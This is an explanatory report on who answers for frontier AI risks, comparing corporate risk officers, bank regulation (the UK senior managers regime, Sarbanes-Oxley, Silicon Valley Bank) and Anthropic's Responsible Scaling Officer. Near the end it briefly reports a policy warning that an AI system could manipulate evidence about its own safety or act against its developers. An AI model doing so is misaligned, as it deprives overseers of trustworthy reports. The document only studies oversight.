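# Who answers for frontier risks: senior executives in companies and central risk bodies in government

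## What accountability for a frontier risk means

A frontier risk is a possible severe harm from something new, such as the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, so there is little past experience to estimate it from. Frontier risks often have no owner, whereas familiar risks usually do. Someone at a bank answers for bad loans, for example, and in England the environment ministry leads on floods. The main remedies tried are to make a named senior executive answerable for the risk within a company, and to set up a central government body with direct access to the president or prime minister. Bank regulators began to press for senior risk officers after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and some AI developers now have similar posts. The United States placed pandemic and cyber offices close to the president, and it and Britain have since set up central bodies for AI.

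### Why new risks lack an owner

Inside an AI company, it is not obvious who is responsible for a dangerous model. The researchers built it, the lawyers know the rules, and a governance team may have written the company's safety commitments. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how a risk can go unmanaged in this situation. Nobody may be responsible for it, two teams may each assume that the other is, or the person responsible may lack the time, information or expertise to manage it. Schuett takes a public database of AI incidents, some severe, as a hint that these gaps matter, but concedes that no public data show how many incidents began with one.

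Timing makes this worse, because a company judges its managers on this year's launches and revenue, while the harm from a new technology may arrive years later and fall mostly on outsiders. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that deadlines and performance targets push executives toward short-term choices unless someone challenges them. They add that bad news gets lost on its way up because each layer of management gains from passing on good news. They assert this without measuring it, though most people who have worked in a large organisation will find it familiar.

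Governments also use time horizons when they assess risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), British ministries assess the impact of each national risk and its likelihood within the next two to five years. Slower-moving risks go into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that this analysis covers AI.

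There is also no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the one regulators have for aviation. American rules demand fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a standard that Campos and colleagues hold up as an example, and regulators can check it against decades of flights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Several AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. Everyone can see the downside when a manager delays a launch on such grounds, but if no disaster follows, the manager cannot prove that the delay prevented one.

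### Answering for a risk and being able to stop it

Responsibility for a risk means doing the work of managing it, while accountability means having to explain a decision or failure to someone who can impose consequences. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities is responsible for the test. The executive who approves the launch is accountable for that decision and can't pass the accountability to the engineer. A risk owner is the person or department assigned to manage a particular risk and accountable for the result.

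Authority to stop something is also different from a duty to advise against it. A chief risk officer is a senior executive who oversees all of an organisation's risks and challenges the managers who take them. Campos and colleagues want this officer to answer for the quality of the risk process but not to own any risk or make the decisions, because people who both decide and advise have a conflict of interest. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but an adviser who does the job perfectly and is overruled answers only for the quality of the warning, even if disaster follows. Giving the adviser a veto solves that problem, but an officer who has approved a launch is no longer an independent critic of it.

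### The three lines model

Many large companies divide this work using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes the standard text. It revised the model in 2020 and updated the text in 2024.

The first line is the managers who make and sell the product. They are responsible for managing the risk because they take it. Schuett suggests that in an AI company this responsibility runs from the lead researcher on a project up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between two top executives, because that dilutes the responsibility.

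Risk and compliance specialists form the second line. They supply expertise, monitor what the managers do and challenge it. This line includes the chief risk officer, whom the IIA allows to report directly to the board of directors as well as to the chief executive. Even so, the duty to manage the risk stays with the managers. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, and the IIA disagree somewhat about how independent the specialists can be. The Basel Committee counts risk management among the functions that are independent of management. The IIA considers risk specialists part of management and never fully independent of it, whatever the reporting lines.

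Internal audit is the third line. Its staff work for the company but answer to the board, which hires and fires the chief auditor and can meet that person without executives in the room. Auditors check both the managers and the risk specialists. To stay independent, they make no management decisions, so they cannot halt anything. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), a later paper by Schuett, explains that the chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, while the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust that report.

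The board sits above all of them and often assigns the subject to a board committee, a group of directors who oversee it and check senior management. In finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) defines a risk committee as one that advises the full board on how much risk to accept and oversees how senior management carries that out. The board has the most power, since it can replace the chief executive, but the least information. Outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, which is the main reason for giving them their own auditors.

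The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies the scheme to jobs at developers of general-purpose AI. A head of research or product can own the risk. A chief risk officer or a vice president for safety can monitor it, as long as they do not also run research or product development. A chief auditor provides assurance, and a board committee or another independent body oversees the whole scheme.

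It is unclear how well any of this works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk.

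Critics cited by Schuett say that risk specialists are too close to the people pursuing profit, often know too little to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what managers choose to show them. Others say that three layers of checking create a false sense of security: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The complaint about expertise probably applies most strongly to AI, where the people who understand a new model best tend to be those who built it. Schuett replies that these are faults of execution, and that companies should ask how to apply the three layers well. AI developers still need to improve their risk governance, for which the twelve companies graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had a median score of 20 per cent.

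### Lead departments and the centre of government

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed the three lines model for the state as well, but governments mostly start from a different arrangement. Britain uses the lead government department model, in which each national risk belongs to one ministry that plans for it and runs the response. Under the August 2023 version of the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the Cabinet Office picks the lead, usually the ministry that already makes policy on the subject. That ministry must spot the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, prepare for it, and coordinate the response and recovery. The lead can change, as when the environment ministry responds to a flood in England and the housing ministry takes over the recovery.

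Accountability then follows the ordinary chain of command, from the ministry's top civil servant to the minister in charge, and from the minister to Parliament. This makes an institution responsible for a risk, but it can be hard to identify a responsible person. In December 2025 a parliamentarian asked who the science ministry's chief risk officer for national security was. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) replied by describing registers, regular reports to senior staff and an audit committee, but did not name anyone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the public risk register to assign each risk to a department or team, especially when a risk spans several.

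The centre of government consists of the offices that serve the head of government and coordinate ministries. These are the White House staff in Washington and chiefly the Cabinet Office in London. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and Cabinet, acts as headquarters for the civil service, and steps in when a crisis is too large for one ministry to handle. According to the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book*, the most serious emergencies may activate COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis machinery, and the Cabinet Office then coordinates the central response.

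The centre's role beyond that came into dispute after Covid-19, when the public inquiry called for the Cabinet Office to lead on emergencies that affect the whole system. The UK Government partly agreed. The Cabinet Office now leads on each such risk jointly with a ministry, but the ministries keep their role. In its reply to the inquiry, the government argued that ministries have the expertise, the tools and the relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating their duties at the centre would blur who was in charge. This argument is persuasive for power cuts, because the energy ministry knows the grid operators, but weaker for a risk so new that no ministry yet has the expertise or the relationships.

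### An invented case: the model and the pathogen

Suppose an AI company has trained a model but not yet released it. A biologist on the testing team finds that it can guide someone with no laboratory training through the hard steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

When a test raises a warning, the lead researcher must hear first, and then the head of research, who owns the risk. The chief risk officer must hear separately, to judge whether the test was sound and what the company must do under its safety framework, the published policy on how it assesses severe risks and who decides whether a model goes ahead. The chief executive and the board's safety committee come next. The chief auditor need not know that day, but must be able to check later whether the warning reached the board intact. The weak point is near the start, because if the testers work for the head of research, the person with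 the most to gain from the launch controls how the bad news is passed on.

Far fewer people can halt the model than need to know about it. The head of research can halt it unless the chief executive overrules the decision. The chief risk officer can only object, unless the company has granted a veto. The board can order a stop if it hears in time, but a committee that meets every few months may not. Campos and colleagues argue that development itself must pause when safeguards fall short, because an AI system can do harm before release. In this case, a thief could copy the model while the launch is on hold, so an officer who could stop only the launch could not contain the danger.

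Now suppose that the company rings the British government. Ministers wrote in the foreword to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report that biological danger regularly tops the National Risk Register. But under the 2023 list of lead departments, who leads on a biological emergency depends on how the pathogen got out. In England the health ministry leads on natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. The workplace safety regulator handles enforcement when a pathogen escapes from a workplace. The Home Office, the interior ministry, leads on most malicious releases.

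In this case, nothing has got out. Health officials could reason that misuse of a model means an attack, and that attacks belong to the Home Office. The Home Office could treat the problem as a faulty AI product and leave it to the science ministry, whose AI risk register covers the full range of AI dangers. The science ministry could reply that pathogens belong to health. The business ministry, which does not lead on outbreaks or biological attacks, could see a company with a late product and leave it to the others. On paper the Home Office has the best claim to lead, because its duty covers preventing an attack as well as responding to one, but it would need the science ministry's knowledge of AI. The choice of lead also depends on whether the event is an attack or an outbreak, and if people later fell ill, officials might not know which it was for some time.

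When it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on whom to choose and coordinates in the meantime. But this rule applies only once an emergency has occurred, and the telephone call was meant to prevent one. Even a ministry that accepted the problem might have little power to act on it. In its July 2025 resilience plan, the UK Government acknowledged that it had few legal means to intervene quickly, against a company's will, in behaviour that might cause an emergency. It promised to consider new powers in a review of emergency law, which is due to report in March 2027.

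### Five questions

Job titles reveal little about where accountability lies, in a company or in a state. The answers to five questions reveal more.

1. Who is named? It may be a person, a committee or a whole department, and the larger the group, the easier it is for each member to point to another.
2. To whom do they report? In government the strongest form is a direct line, a formal right to report to the head of government without passing through a department or its minister. In a company the equivalent is access to the board that does not depend on the chief executive.
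3. What can they stop? They may have power over a launch, over training or over nothing at all, in which case they advise.
4. Who can remove them? An officer who serves at the pleasure of the person they are meant to check has a reason to keep quiet. For public bodies the question extends to abolition. A statutory body, one created by an act of the legislature, is safer here, because the head of government cannot abolish it alone.
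5. What happens to them if they fail? They might lose the job, lose pay, face a fine or a public inquiry, or carry on as before.

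## Banks: named senior managers and chief risk officers

Banking has the longest record of assigning risks to named executives, and economists have measured some of the results. After the financial crisis, Britain made senior bankers personally accountable for the parts of the business they run. American rules require the largest banks to have a chief risk officer, and a separate law makes the heads of every listed company certify its accounts.

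### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British regulators punished very few of the people who had run failed banks. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

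The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA checks whether banks are financially sound, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. The two regulators designate certain jobs as senior management functions, including chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer. A regulator must normally approve a person before a bank can put them in one of these jobs.

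Each senior manager needs a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she is accountable for. The bank also draws up a map of how the statements fit together. If two managers each think the other is handling a risk, these documents should show the gap before anything goes wrong.

When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area. It must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in the job could reasonably be expected to take, so a manager who took sensible precautions and was unlucky has a defence. Parliament originally passed a harsher version, under which managers would have had to prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped it before the regime began. The regulator can't enforce the duty unless the bank has broken a rule, so a similar duty would be much weaker in an industry with few rules.

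Managers must also follow conduct rules, such as being open with the regulators. The regulators can impose unlimited fines and ban people from the industry. Making a reckless decision that brings down a bank is a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, though nobody had been convicted of it by 2025. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs, hence the "certification" in the regime's name.

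A failure at TSB, a British retail bank, shows what "reasonable steps" means in practice. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule with the same reasonable-steps test. The supplier that built the platform had assured TSB that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check.

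### Few fines and a favourable survey

Fines on individuals are rare, and the four best known up to 2025 total about £2.2 million. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to unmask an anonymous whistleblower, and kept his job. The FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 in 2024 for not telling it about a tax penalty. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley for misleading the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and set a fine of about £1.1 million. These three fines were for how a chief executive treated a whistleblower or the regulator, and only the fourth, Abarca's, was for how someone had managed a risk.

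This does not prove that the regime has failed, because managers may behave better when they know the regulator has their names. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and admits that cases take a long time to bring. A supervisor can ask the named manager what they have done about a problem, and may never need to open a case. We therefore need evidence other than the number of fines to judge whether the regime works.

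The main attempt to assess whether the regime works is the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95 per cent of the 120 firms surveyed said that the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, a piece for a professional body, that these firms were less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions that the PRA regulates. A worse problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator. Reid's interviewees would discuss the regime only anonymously, which suggests that people do not speak freely about it on the record. The survey also measured opinions, and nobody has shown that British banks fail less often or lose less money because of the regime.

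### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

HM Treasury (2025) opened a consultation on the regime in July 2025 as part of a drive to cut the cost of regulation and promote growth. According to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable. The regulators published their first set of final rules in April 2026, and most of them took effect within two days.

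The changes so far are mostly administrative. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) covers criminal record checks, references, the directory of staff, the paperwork for statements and maps, and the 12-week rule, which lets a firm use a stand-in when a senior manager is unexpectedly absent. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, reports that this rule drew most of the comments on the PRA's proposals and that firms asked for a looser version.

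HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes to shorten the deadline for approving a senior manager from three months to two. This will make little difference, since the FCA (2026) reports that it already decides 94.7 per cent of applications within two months, and the PRA 98 per cent. Larger cuts to the regime need new legislation, and until that passes, the named manager, the statement of responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps all remain.

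### Signing the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States adopted a narrower form of personal accountability in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must sign its annual and quarterly reports. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in those controls.

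The words "to their knowledge" allow executives to defend themselves by saying they didn't know. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In Britain, a regulator could have asked what a reasonable chief executive would have done to find out.

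The two schemes give different answers to the five questions about accountability:

| Question | Senior Managers Regime | Sarbanes-Oxley certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | Everyone in a designated job, including the chief risk officer | The chief executive and the finance chief |
| To whom do they report? | Their usual superiors, but the regulator can question them directly | Their usual superiors; the certificate is public |
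| What can they stop? | Only what their job already allows | The filing, by refusing to sign |
| Who can remove them? | The firm, or a regulator that bans them | The board, or a regulator or court that bars them |
| What happens if they fail? | Unlimited fines, a ban and, in extreme cases, prison | Repayment of bonuses, fines of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate |

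The British regime covers many more kinds of risk than the American signature requirement, but it gives a chief risk officer no new power to halt anything. The American requirement gives a finance chief some power, because refusing to sign forces the company to explain why its report is late. The requirement works partly because outside auditors can check accounts against an accepted standard.

### Did stronger risk officers help in the crisis?

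Two studies of American banks tested whether the position of the chief risk officer mattered in the financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) examined 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These companies held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

They gave each company a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, using six facts from its public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive and was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. By 2008 every company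 in the sample had a chief risk officer, so they would have learned little from the job title alone.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, companies whose score was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the next year. That would reduce an average fall of 4.7 per cent to between about 4.1 and 4.4 per cent, which is a useful improvement but would not have saved a bank that was about to collapse.

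In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, a company whose earlier score was one standard deviation higher had about 11 per cent lower tail risk, and its return on assets was higher by 89 per cent of the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on these figures because they do not account for unmeasured differences between banks. Better-scoring banks also seemed at first, as expected, to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link was no longer significant once the study allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many.

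It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two parts of the score, the officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits in the crisis, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with a more active and experienced board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part had a significant effect on its own. A company that hires a powerful risk officer but keeps a passive board may not get the full benefit.

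Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom a bank's chief risk officer reported to. They collected 2006 data on 372 American banks and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38 per cent. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to how a bank's shares performed.

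The risk officer's reporting line seemed to matter a great deal. Aebi and colleagues had this information for 85 banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than other banks, after controls. Returns were 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth has reason to play down a risk officer's warnings.

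These effects are very large, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could have changed the result. The study also measured outcomes for shareholders, who can do well at a bank that leaves the public with its losses. Still, the direction of the effects is consistent with the argument for independent access to the board.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. They estimated that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to make up for this, while the average committee met about four times.

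### Careful banks may choose strong risk officers

None of this proves that the officers made the banks safer. A bank with cautious directors may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case it would have survived the crisis with a weaker officer too. Or a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to control them, which would make good officers look useless.

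Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of the first pattern. The banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in later years, and did not strengthen it more than the others did.

They dealt with this in two main ways. First, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removed the effect of any culture that stayed the same, and the link to lower tail risk remained. But a bank's culture can also change, for instance when a scare leads it to sell risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. So they also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank does not control what its peers do, so this part of the score should not reflect its own sudden caution, and it was still linked to lower tail risk.

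This second method fails if something else about banks of a certain size affected both their risk management and their later losses. A new American law had just loosened the limits on what banks could do and may have affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in caution cannot explain the whole result, and accept that both explanations are probably partly right.

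Aebi and colleagues were less able to rule out other explanations. They used reporting lines from before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused them. They also controlled for each bank's performance in 1998, which captures some of its culture. But they say they had no valid way to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of an unmeasured trait. Their study is a reason to prefer a reporting line to the board, but it doesn't show how much safer that line makes a bank.

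### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent, which had about $212 billion in assets, had gone without a chief risk officer for most of the previous year.

Early in 2022, bank supervisors and SVB Financial Group both concluded that the company's chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of the bank's failure, the chief executive said in February that he intended to replace the officer, who left in April. Insurance Journal (2023), citing a company filing, reports that the officer stopped doing the job in April but stayed with the company until October. The post was vacant until a successor started in December.

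For those eight months, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. Many were new, and in August they were still completing their first assessments. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a breach of the rules for large banks, but chose not to because the company was looking for a suitable candidate. In Britain, the bank would have had to put forward a named person for approval long before eight months had passed.

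The bank had many problems besides the vacancy, and many of them were older. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review records that the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month the risk officer left, managers responded to a breach by changing the assumptions in their model. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals, and managers switched to less demanding assumptions for those tests too.

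Senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns and included no measure of risk. Supervisors found that internal audit did not challenge management enough and that the board's oversight was inadequate. In the three lines model, the managers took the risk, the risk specialists missed it or had no leader, and the auditors caught neither failure. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

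A good chief risk officer might have objected to the new assumptions and the lost hedges, but the board would have had to listen, and according to the review it put short-run profits ahead of managing risk. The previous officer held the job for years while the problems grew, which suggests that filling the job is not enough. The case is only weak evidence that the vacancy caused the failure.

The supervisors also had an accountability problem. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. In September 2026 it announced the first findings of a new review by an outside firm, Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022. Some staff thought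 it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and it was unclear who had authority to decide.

The new review is politically contested. It rejects the earlier conclusion that looser regulation after 2018 slowed supervisors. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of rewriting history and has pointed to Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, the official who oversaw that period. But both reviews found confusion among supervisors over who had the authority to decide, so the problem is not limited to companies.

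### Objections to personal accountability

Many firms complain that personal accountability produces paperwork. Although the regulator bears the burden of proof, a manager who may have to answer its case has good reason to record every step, useful or not, and to demand written assurances from everyone below. A focus on paperwork can also arise without a British-style regime. Silicon Valley Bank's directors often treated supervisors' findings as items to close rather than as warnings about the bank. The counterargument is that without records a regulator can't tell a careful manager from a careless one. Abarca was fined despite having an assurance from the supplier, so written assurances alone do not protect a manager. The 2026 reforms also suggest that regulators can remove much of the form-filling without changing the duty itself.

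Fear of blame may do more damage by slowing decisions. For example, supervisors waited for certainty before acting against Silicon Valley Bank, though part of the problem was that nobody knew who was entitled to decide. A clearly designated decision-maker would at least have been accountable for the delay as well as for a mistaken intervention.

Others worry that naming individuals creates scapegoats. Regulators fined only the head of technology over TSB's computer failure, although the chief executive and the board were also involved in the decision to go ahead. A chief risk officer is even easier to blame, since the job title seems to cover everything. The best protection is to write down each person's responsibilities before anyone knows the outcome. At Silicon Valley Bank, such statements would have identified the executives in charge of finance and treasury as responsible for the missing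 hedges, along with whoever held the risk job.

Good candidates may also refuse a job that could end in a ban, though the evidence on this is thin. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the PRA's evaluation found a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence of the regime, which may mean that firms choose people who look safe to a regulator. But the industry has not asked for abolition. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) records widespread appetite among the firms consulted for a simpler regime that kept its benefits. Firms have reasons to be polite to their regulator, but they readily asked for other changes.

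### Applying the regime to AI developers

Bankers can estimate many risks from experience, such as how often borrowers default, and researchers can measure tail risk from some 250 trading days a year. Even so, a study of 72 bank holding companies over 16 years could not fully separate the effect of risk officers from the effect of the banks' own caution. Nobody could run a similar study on AI, because there are only a handful of developers and the catastrophes have not happened. The case for named risk officers at AI developers will have to rest on the example of banking and on common sense.

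The parts of bank risk management that depend on past losses transfer badly to AI. A bank can set a limit on interest rate risk and know when it has exceeded it, but an AI developer has to decide for itself how much help with a biological weapon is too much and which test would reveal it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers got around a limit by changing an assumption, even though banks have understood interest rate risk for generations. A similar change would be easier to defend and harder to detect if the assumption were about a new kind of AI model.

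Naming responsible executives does not require loss data. An AI company could write a statement of responsibilities now, and a regulator could notice when a post was empty. The reasonable-steps test can also work without a history of disasters. TSB had never made that move before, but the PRA could still judge whether an executive had checked a supplier's promise. A regulator could similarly ask an AI executive who had tested the model, whether the testers had enough time, and what the executive did with an unwelcome result.

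"Reasonable" would be harder to define for AI executives. Bank regulators can compare a manager with thousands of others in similar jobs, while the leading AI developers are few and their practices are new. If all of them test too little, a manager who tests as much as the others may look reasonable. Regulators would also need rules to enforce, staff who understand the models, and the power to approve or ban executives. Safety records are another gap, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a documentation system for frontier AI that draws on liability rules in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. An investigator could use these records to work out what an executive knew and did.

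Investors are unlikely to apply the pressure instead. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management earned higher share returns during the crisis but not in normal years. An AI developer with a powerful risk officer would probably see no benefit to its share price until something had gone badly wrong, and perhaps not even then if the harm fell on other people.

No one yet seems to have developed a proposal to put the executives of AI developers under a regime like Britain's. The debate in finance is about banks and insurers that use AI. Some years ago their regulators asked whether AI needed its own named senior manager, and respondents generally opposed the idea, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The Mills Review, a more recent look at AI in financial services, also recommended adapting the existing regime gradually, as the software vendor Curvestone reports.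 That makes sense for a bank whose lending software goes wrong, because an executive already answers for lending, but it does not cover the company that trained the model.

For developers, the best-known alternative is to hold the company liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by its model. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, and the company could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. This avoids the argument over reasonable steps. But the company would pay only after a catastrophe, when it might no longer have the money, and the executive who approved the launch might have left years before. A senior managers regime could hold that executive responsible earlier, for a skipped test or an ignored warning, if a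 rule already required the company to run the test or act on the warning.

Governments would probably find the banking model even harder to copy than AI developers would. An AI developer, like a bank, is a company with a board that can hire a risk officer, listen to that person and dismiss the chief executive.

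## Anthropic: a designated officer who decides with the chief executive

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already has a named executive for catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Officer, though no regulator approves the appointment. The post is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in September 2023. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the company has assessed its risks well enough and whether its plans for a model can go ahead.

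### The officer's job

The latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It gives the officer six duties:

1. Propose changes to the policy when needed.
2. Approve decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments.
3. Check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.
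5. Receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy.
6. Make the judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

A bank would divide this work between the managers who approve products and a compliance department.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post, both alongside another senior job. The first, Sam McCandlish, was also chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Kaplan probably still held the post in April 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed the chief science officer among those who could veto a big advance in capabilities.

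Outsiders may still find it hard to tell who answers for safety. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that when a research group published a review of Anthropic's work in November 2026, McCandlish wrote in a public reply, "I lead much of our safety work".

### From draft to decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly released model and some that only staff use. The report describes what the models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

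The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the chapter on whether Claude models might act against their developers' intentions. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer for this chapter because Anthropic's own policy warns that an AI system could manipulate the evidence about its safety.

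The draft and the staff criticism then go to the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for models. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Its wording suggests that both must approve, which would give each a veto.

After the chief executive and the designated officer approve the report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. This should help with the old problem of bad news not reaching the top of a company. But the board normally learns of a decision after the two executives have made it.

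If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report. If staff start using a powerful new model between reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

An AI company can argue that its new model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives' approval.

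When the company relies on this argument and thinks that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also explain in writing how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use this account to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

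It makes sense not to leave this argument to the executives, because every leading developer could use it at the same time to justify going ahead. But interpreting the policy is the officer's job, so the officer would presumably decide when the argument plays a "major" role.

The Trust's approval should carry more weight than another executive's, because its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and its newest member is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust has a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have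 to act through those directors.

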